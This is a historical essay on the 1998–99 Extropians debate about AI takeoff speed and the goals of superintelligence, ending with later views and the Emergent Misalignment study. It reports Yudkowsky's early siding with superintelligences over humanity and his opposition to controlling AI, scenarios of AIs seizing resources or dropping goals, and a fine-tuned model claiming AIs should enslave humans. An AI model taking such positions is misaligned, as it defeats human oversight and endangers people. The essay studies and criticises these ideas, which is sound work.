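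Nobody in the debate had a measured value for *r*. Porter had suggested building models of this kind, with an assumed relation between a mind's resources and the difficulty of making it more intelligent, but he added the programmer's warning "Garbage In, Garbage Out".

### Hanson's objections

Hanson had already argued in his written comment that the work does get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further study eventually falls. Factory workers improve more slowly the longer they do a job. For decades computers had made chip engineers much "smarter", but Moore's law, the regular improvement of computer chips, had not sped up, because the chips had become harder to design.

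On 18 September Hanson tested the speed-up calculation against history. If the pace of chip progress depended on total human thought, the tripling of the world's population since 1930 should have shortened the doubling time, but it had not. If the pace depended on the number of hardware researchers, doubling that number should halve the doubling time, which he did not think anyone would expect. He asked whether anybody had figures on research staff.

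The comparison with staff numbers is a weaker objection than it seems. Extra researchers may duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results, while a researcher who thinks twice as fast can complete the same sequence of steps in half the time. The engineers' use of computers is a closer parallel, though the computers sped up only part of their work.

Hanson objected on economic grounds that if faster minds made some kinds of production cheaper, world output would jump once and then grow at its old pace. This is correct for a single improvement, but Yudkowsky was describing a chain of improvements, each bringing the next one sooner. Hanson allowed that growth might speed up as the world economy gets larger, but that effect had been at work for millennia and gave no reason to expect more than the historical acceleration. In a June 1998 paper, he estimated from past trends that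 the world might enter a much faster mode of growth in about 150 years. A new technology could make this happen sooner only if it greatly raised the return on even the worst investments people expected to make, which would require improving almost every form of capital.

Sullivan objected to a different premise, that "constant, unenhanced minds" had produced the progress so far. Engineers already used programs to lay out new chips and simulate them before building them, so each generation of chips helped design the next. He doubted that people could have built the chips of 1998 without their predecessors. This feedback loop had produced steady doubling, and Sullivan saw no reason why the next step should make progress explosive rather than exponential. But people were still part of the loop, and their speed did not change. If they were the bottleneck, past progress is a poor guide to what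 would happen after machines replaced them.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He agreed that it did not describe a plausible situation, since nothing justified extending the doublings for ever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still called it a "least-case argument", because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He argued that nobody could rely on the human record of progress once machines could affect the pace of research.

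His own scenario depended more on software. He expected someone to write a "seed AI", a program that can improve its own design and may start far below human level. The last stage of its growth might take a fraction of a second. He thought he could build a machine of superhuman scientific ability within five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. With substantially less computing power, building the machine might take him ten years.

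This makes the case harder to assess. Hanson could compare the calculation's assumptions with history, but the new estimate rested on Yudkowsky's confidence in a program he had not written. Yudkowsky admitted to having only a good amateur's grasp of nanotechnology and quantum computing, and he relied on Drexler for his claims about fast hardware. A week earlier, he had told Hanson that the dispute came down either to the dynamics of a specific AI or to "battling analogies", which could not settle anything, but without a working seed AI he was largely left with analogies himself.

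### More's "Surge" and Benford's "resistive term"

More had no doubt that people would build human-level AI, but he questioned what Vinge expected to happen next. He thought a human-level machine would be easy to speed up, but the faster machine would still have a limited imagination and need to run experiments and wait for the results. He also noted that cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not managed to make themselves smarter. He thought large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

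The comparison with cognitive scientists is not quite fair, because a program is much easier to alter and copy than a brain. John Clark, a subscriber to the list, pointed out that an AI could pass on acquired improvements directly, as human culture does but human bodies do not. Hanson accepted that this would make change faster, other things being equal, but said the dispute was over how much faster.

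More also argued that the rest of the world would hold back a superintelligence, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". A superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. More thought the most likely form of superintelligence was a close combination of people and machines. He thought this could spread quickly, but that economic habits and institutions would still slow its effects.

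Benford took a metaphor from physics, where friction can keep a quantity from growing without limit. "Every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term," he wrote. He had in mind glitches, power failures and the hostility of everyone left behind. Vinge replied that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on other people.

Suppose that each doubling in Yudkowsky's series also takes a fixed six months for building and testing new chips, which faster thinking cannot shorten. The first four doublings then take 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 years, and later ones approach six months but never take less, so the speed never becomes infinite. Computers would still become about 4,000 times faster in ten years, compared with 32 times at the old pace, which could fairly be called a surge. The result depends on the length of the delay, which might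 be very short for a program that rewrites itself on computers it already has. More's argument is therefore much stronger against sudden change in factories and institutions than against a sudden rise in intelligence.

### Vinge's ranking

Vinge called a very fast passage to superhuman intelligence a "hard takeoff" and a gradual one a "soft takeoff". Hanson's comment quoted him as giving "about a century" for a soft takeoff. In 1993 Vinge had suggested, based on his analogy with evolution, that the world might change beyond recognition within a month or two of the runaway, or even a day or two.

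Hanson objected on 7 September that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed. He added that computers had become vastly faster over the past century, yet progress had not sped up much. Finney replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total thinking power to matter, and that this would change within a few decades. Hanson answered that even if total computing power was the right measure, it might double only every two years, which was perhaps too slow for Vinge's scenario.

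In the message of 15 September that Hanson forwarded the next day, Vinge ranked the possibilities, though he called betting on them "really foolish":

1. A very hard takeoff, arising from computing spread finely over many small devices or processes.
2. No singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Tied for third, intelligence amplification, in which people become superhuman by working closely with computers, and "Metaman", a very gentle takeoff in which humanity and its machines form a single superorganism.

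He therefore ranked the most violent outcome first, no singularity second, and the gradual change that More, Hanson and Chislenko expected after both. He gave no probabilities, and elsewhere in the exchange he said he hoped for a soft takeoff because it would be much safer.

In *Technological Singularity*, another version of his 1993 paper, Vinge had expected devising the software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts. In 1998 he called the possible barrier "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this law, the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubled every two years, software would gain only the same fixed amount each time. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, but he suggested a way to tell. If programmers went on specifying exactly how systems worked, he would bet on the barrier. If the most powerful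 systems came from unpredictable, biological methods, and people began to describe them in terms that suited animals, he thought the singularity was probably on its way.

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky still thought that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world very quickly, and Hanson still expected the gains to come from many sources and spread through the economy.

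### The forecasts and the record

Yudkowsky had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", though he called this a target, not a prediction. His guess was the same as Vinge's, between 2005 and 2030. The target year passed without a singularity, but as of December 2026 the range has four years left and looks much more plausible than it did for most of the years since. In Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*, a friend who met More through the Extropians list recalls finding its timelines "unrealistically optimistic", but is now far more hopeful of rapid progress because of the AI boom.

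Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, the route Bostrom thought would work soon after the hardware was ready. Neither nanotechnology nor uploading came first. Developers train these networks rather than specify their behaviour line by line, which Vinge had considered a sign that software would not remain a barrier.

The speed is harder to judge. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), by the evaluator METR, estimated how long the tasks that AI completes half the time would take a skilled human. The tasks were largely in software. For the best models of that date, the length was about an hour, and it had doubled about every seven months, with signs of a faster recent trend. Sullivan expected steady doubling, though this was much quicker than the two-year doubling of computer speeds. Yudkowsky's feedback loop would make each doubling come sooner than the last,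 and the faster recent trend is a first hint of that.

Greater spending or new human ideas could also have caused this acceleration. So far the change has taken years, far less than the century Vinge gave for a soft takeoff and far more than the month or two he gave for a hard one.

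## What goals superhuman minds would have, and what could go wrong

The speed of a takeoff would matter much less if superhuman minds were certain to treat people well. Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed about what such minds would want. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would have whatever values its makers gave it. Yudkowsky expected it to discover what was truly good, and thought it dangerous to impose any other goal. They set out these views in their 1998 comments and argued about them on the Extropians list until March 1999.

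### Bostrom's tracks

Bostrom reasoned that people would either create the first superintelligences or become them, and so should be able to influence their values. Such minds would keep those values and have technology powerful enough to make the world fit them. He rejected the idea that any sufficiently intelligent being will "revolt" and take up a worthy cause, which he considered at most a law of human psychology. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

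This led him to what he called the track hypothesis. A forecaster would list the values that many of the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value has an "attractor", the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. If the value is pleasure, the superintelligence rearranges matter into whatever structures hold the most pleasure. Once events are on a track, they follow it to the end, so a few plausible values would lead to only a few possible futures. Bostrom admitted that it might still be hard to work out what the final structures would look like.

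The hypothesis assumes a machine that wants as much as possible of one thing. Most people value several things and are content with enough of some of them, and a machine with similar values might have no simple end state. The hypothesis also assumes that the makers succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence could end up with values nobody intended, but only if someone made "a serious mistake". If such mistakes are easy to make, the list of tracks becomes very long, and knowing what the makers wanted does little to help predict the result.

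### Yudkowsky's allegiance

Yudkowsky opened his comment by warning that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity. He wrote that he did not know whether superintelligences would improve people or take them apart for their atoms, but "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them."

His reason was that people don't know what is ultimately good. Superintelligences would be better at working it out, more likely to be influenced by it and better able to bring it about. He thought anyone who cared about the good should therefore help create them, even without knowing what they would do. If they exterminated someone, their reasons would be so compelling that the victim, given the same intelligence, would agree to die.

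Yudkowsky acknowledged that this depends on moral questions having true answers that any intelligent mind can find. If morality is arbitrary, varies with the observer and comes from evolution, he could be "suicidally wrong", though he thought immortality and godhood might be worth the risk. He bet on objective morality partly because the truth usually turns out to be objective and external to us. That is weak support, since the success of physics does not show that morality is like physics.

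Yudkowsky's case against imposed goals is stronger, because it doesn't require an objective morality. A programmer can write "serve humans" into an AI, but the AI acts on what those symbols mean inside it, and that can change as it rewrites itself. "Humans" might come to include robots, or "serve" might come to mean exterminate. He thought elaborate safeguards would make matters worse, because a falsehood spreads through a reasoning system in ways nobody foresees. He wrote that programmers should never lie to an AI and should never try to control it except with truthful logic.

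Broderick thought this placed too much faith in human understanding, since no human can know in advance what another intelligence will find arbitrary or illogical. On 12 September 1998 Yudkowsky answered that it would be suicidal to treat this uncertainty as permission to add any controls one liked.

### The interim goal system

Yudkowsky still had to explain why an AI with no imposed goals would do anything. His answer was the "interim goal system", part of a long design document. He posted the document about half finished in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)* so that people could use it in the singularity debate (Yudkowsky, 1998). In February 1999 he explained the reasoning again to Bostrom.

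The AI begins with a blank slate. It considers the statement P, that at least one goal has a value other than zero, and gives it an unknown probability *p*. If P is false, all choices are equally good. The difference in expected value between two choices, A and B, is therefore:

*p* × (value of A if P is true − value of B if P is true) + (1 − *p*) × 0

As long as *p* is above zero, its size doesn't affect which choice is best. The AI can therefore act as if some worthwhile goal, G, exists, without knowing what it is. Thinking about G should help achieve it, so that becomes an interim goal. Yudkowsky also argued that a superintelligence could probably work out what G is and would then pursue it, so creating one becomes another interim goal.

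He considered this design safer because every goal rests on reasons. If the reasoning went wrong, the goals would lose their support and the AI would become inert, whereas an AI with an imposed goal would keep pursuing it.

The arithmetic is correct, but it gives no information about G. To prefer A to B, the AI needs some reason to think that A serves G better, and all the moral content has to come from that reason. The two cases also leave out the possibility that nothing is valuable in itself but people still care what happens to them. A mind whose reasoning fails also might not stop, since bad reasoning often leads to a wrong conclusion instead of none.

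### The argument on the list

On 4 December 1998 Bostrom disputed the premise that nobody knows anything about objective morality. He argued that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. If people already knew some moral truths, he reasoned, one of them might be that people then alive should have a chance to survive the singularity. He was fairly sure that waiting a year would be right if it greatly improved everyone's chances.

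Bostrom also argued that a very intelligent mind might know what is good and not care, as some clever and wicked people do, so he wanted its makers to build in strong moral drives. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked Bostrom to define "human", and imagined an AI that used too rigid a definition and kept people alive for ever while forbidding them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. He said errors in the original values might cancel out or build up as the AI improved itself. Where the alternative was extermination, he gave imposed goals about a 1% chance of leading to "paradise". He thought nobody could stop or divert the singularity, which he compared to a three-billion-ton truck.

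Bostrom (1998) proposed taking control early, before development sped up. He said the makers of a superintelligence should define a moral system that placed great value on human survival and on people's gradual change into posthumans, then give the superintelligence a strong desire to follow it. They could also let democratic decisions by humans or their descendants override the other rules. He wrote that "possibly we're fucked" if the makers still got it wrong.

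He added that sparing humanity would be a wise insurance policy even on Yudkowsky's view, because the universe has enough resources to keep some inefficient humans and human life might turn out to have great moral value. This is his best argument against Yudkowsky, because it starts from Yudkowsky's own uncertainty about what is good. In February 1999 Yudkowsky used similar reasoning, but only against AIs less intelligent than humans. He would not let badly programmed ones wipe out humanity, because people might have intrinsic moral value.

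Another subscriber, Billy Brown, doubted that a moral rule would keep its meaning. An AI told not to harm humans might extend the rule to all living things and blow up McDonald's to save the cows. Bostrom thought the makers could easily avoid this by making a superintelligence want to interpret its values as they had intended. That would reduce many problems to one, but the makers would still have to specify this desire correctly, and they may have had no intention about cases they never imagined.

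They also disagreed about whether values would last. Bostrom would leave a superintelligence free to change its fundamental values, because he thought it would not want to. He was "almost tempted" to define a fundamental value as a preference that its owner would not want to change. Yudkowsky objected that people change their fundamental values whenever they change religion. His own had gone from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about the singularity, and finally to doing what is right. Bostrom replied that such changes either are not rational choices, like the changes at puberty, or show that the old values were never fundamental. He considered "do what is right" almost empty as a goal. Bostrom's definition protects his claim from Yudkowsky's counterexamples, but it leaves open whether a real machine would have any fundamental values in that sense.

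Two days before he raised the point about religion, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Comparative AI disasters*, imagined two AIs of the same design, except that Bostrom's started with an unexplained goal to maximise joy and his own started with interim goals. Each then redesigned itself and replaced its goal system with a more efficient one. Yudkowsky's AI could rebuild its goals from the reasons for them, but Bostrom's might mistake the unexplained goal for a leftover of the old design and drop it. A goal stored in one place does have this weakness. But an AI that wanted joy would also have a motive to carry that goal over carefully, at least if it understood what the redesign would do.

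Bostrom and Yudkowsky came closer to agreement than their language suggests. Bostrom was willing to let a superintelligence revise its values once it knew precisely what it was doing, provided it started with respect for human rights. If an objective morality existed, the AI could then find and adopt it. Yudkowsky said he would be happy for the debate to end there, though he still feared that conflicts between initial and interim goals could drive the AI insane. By 24 March 1999 he had separated interim goals from objective morality altogether, requiring the AI to assume only that one option in each choice was "most correct".

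### Rivals, owners and arms races

Other commentators doubted that one machine's values would decide everything. Nielsen suggested that machines might keep to their own niche, an idea he called "Limited AI". Machines that did not compete with people for resources would have little incentive to dominate them, and people might even use the machines, as they use the penicillin mould. Vinge suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster.

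Nielsen's scenario depends on machines having modest goals. Bostrom's park-bench maker is not hostile to humanity, but it could use any matter to make benches, including the matter people live on. Any machine that seeks as much as possible of something would eventually compete with people.

Sandberg was more concerned with owners. He asked whether any technology could be "dominant", meaning that it would give whoever had it first practically unlimited power over everyone else. He set demanding conditions:

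- No other technology can stop it, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration.
- The owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing a similar or competing technology.
- The owner can detect attempts to do so.
- The owner is clearly willing to use it for dominance, even if desperate groups may strike back irrationally.

Nuclear weapons failed this test, since the United States could not stop other countries from building them. Sandberg thought superintelligence would probably fail it too, because research, prototypes and competing groups would exist before anyone succeeded. He also argued that a small group could not get far ahead in every field, because it would lack the necessary specialists. This argument is less convincing for AI than for other technologies, since a group with one capable AI could copy it and train the copies in different fields. A hard takeoff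 would also leave rivals little time to catch up.

Chislenko hoped for a "free-market Society of Mind", in which many agents with different goals would coordinate without coercion, under sophisticated safeguards, and no single mind would take control. He feared "a lop-sided and fragile super-Borg", and urged research on game theory, contracts and secure communication to make the better outcome more likely.

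Having many agents protects people from one machine's mistakes, but competition may still favour harmful agents. In February 1999 Bostrom warned that selection could produce selfish AIs that were indifferent to human welfare and took people's resources. A few days earlier he had mentioned a more hopeful possibility, credited to Hans Moravec, that customers would buy nice robots and not nasty ones, so the nice ones would multiply. But he noted that some buyers would have malicious aims or not care about the danger to others, and he wanted to prohibit them from building badly programmed superintelligent robots.

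Vinge described the most frightening route to disaster in his reply to Sandberg. He imagined two states with military programmes to build a superhuman mind, each convinced that whoever succeeded first would win for good. They would spy on each other with better and better technology until the race reached its final hours, when both would take very big risks. Vinge thought even nuclear war would probably have little effect on the general course of technical progress, but that a hard takeoff during such a race "might be a real extinction event".

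The scenario requires only that both governments believe Sandberg's conditions hold, whether or not they do. It also makes Bostrom's "serious mistake" much more likely, because neither side could risk stopping to check its work.

### What the two men concluded later

Yudkowsky abandoned his 1998 position over several years. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he traced the change to a small objection that occurred to him in 2000. The objection was that some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute where Yudkowsky worked, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money under false pretences. He began to consider what fallback morality an AI should have if it found no objective one. In September 2000, he told a correspondent that he now thought programmers could give an AI default goals for that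 case, which he had not believed two years earlier. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) then set out a design for a benevolent AI.

At first he treated this as a contingency plan. He broke completely with his earlier view after he began to think of intelligence as an "optimization process", which physically steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. Such a process could steer towards anything, given a suitable measure of success. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he concluded that his old design would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". It would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

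In 1998 he had expected the design to fail by going inert. The later account is more plausible, because an AI that acts as if an unknown goal exists always has a reason to gather more means of pursuing it. It has no reason to stop if it doesn't find the goal.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that his underlying error was to assume, without noticing, that "right" meant whatever reasoning would compel any mind to act. He had never justified the claim that this is what people mean by the word. He also accepted Bostrom's view that advanced minds tend to keep their values. In his example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed.

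In 2012 Bostrom generalized the idea behind the park benches into the orthogonality thesis. He took intelligence to mean roughly skill at finding means to ends, and argued that almost any level of it could go with almost any goal. He allowed weak exceptions, since a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex motivations. The track hypothesis had largely assumed that makers can reliably produce the mind they want. The orthogonality thesis doesn't show this, because it concerns only which minds are possible.

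Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that values trained into a model can be fragile. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the retrained model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model's values came from training, as Bostrom would have expected, but training also changed them in a way the examples did not specify, which is closer to what Yudkowsky feared.
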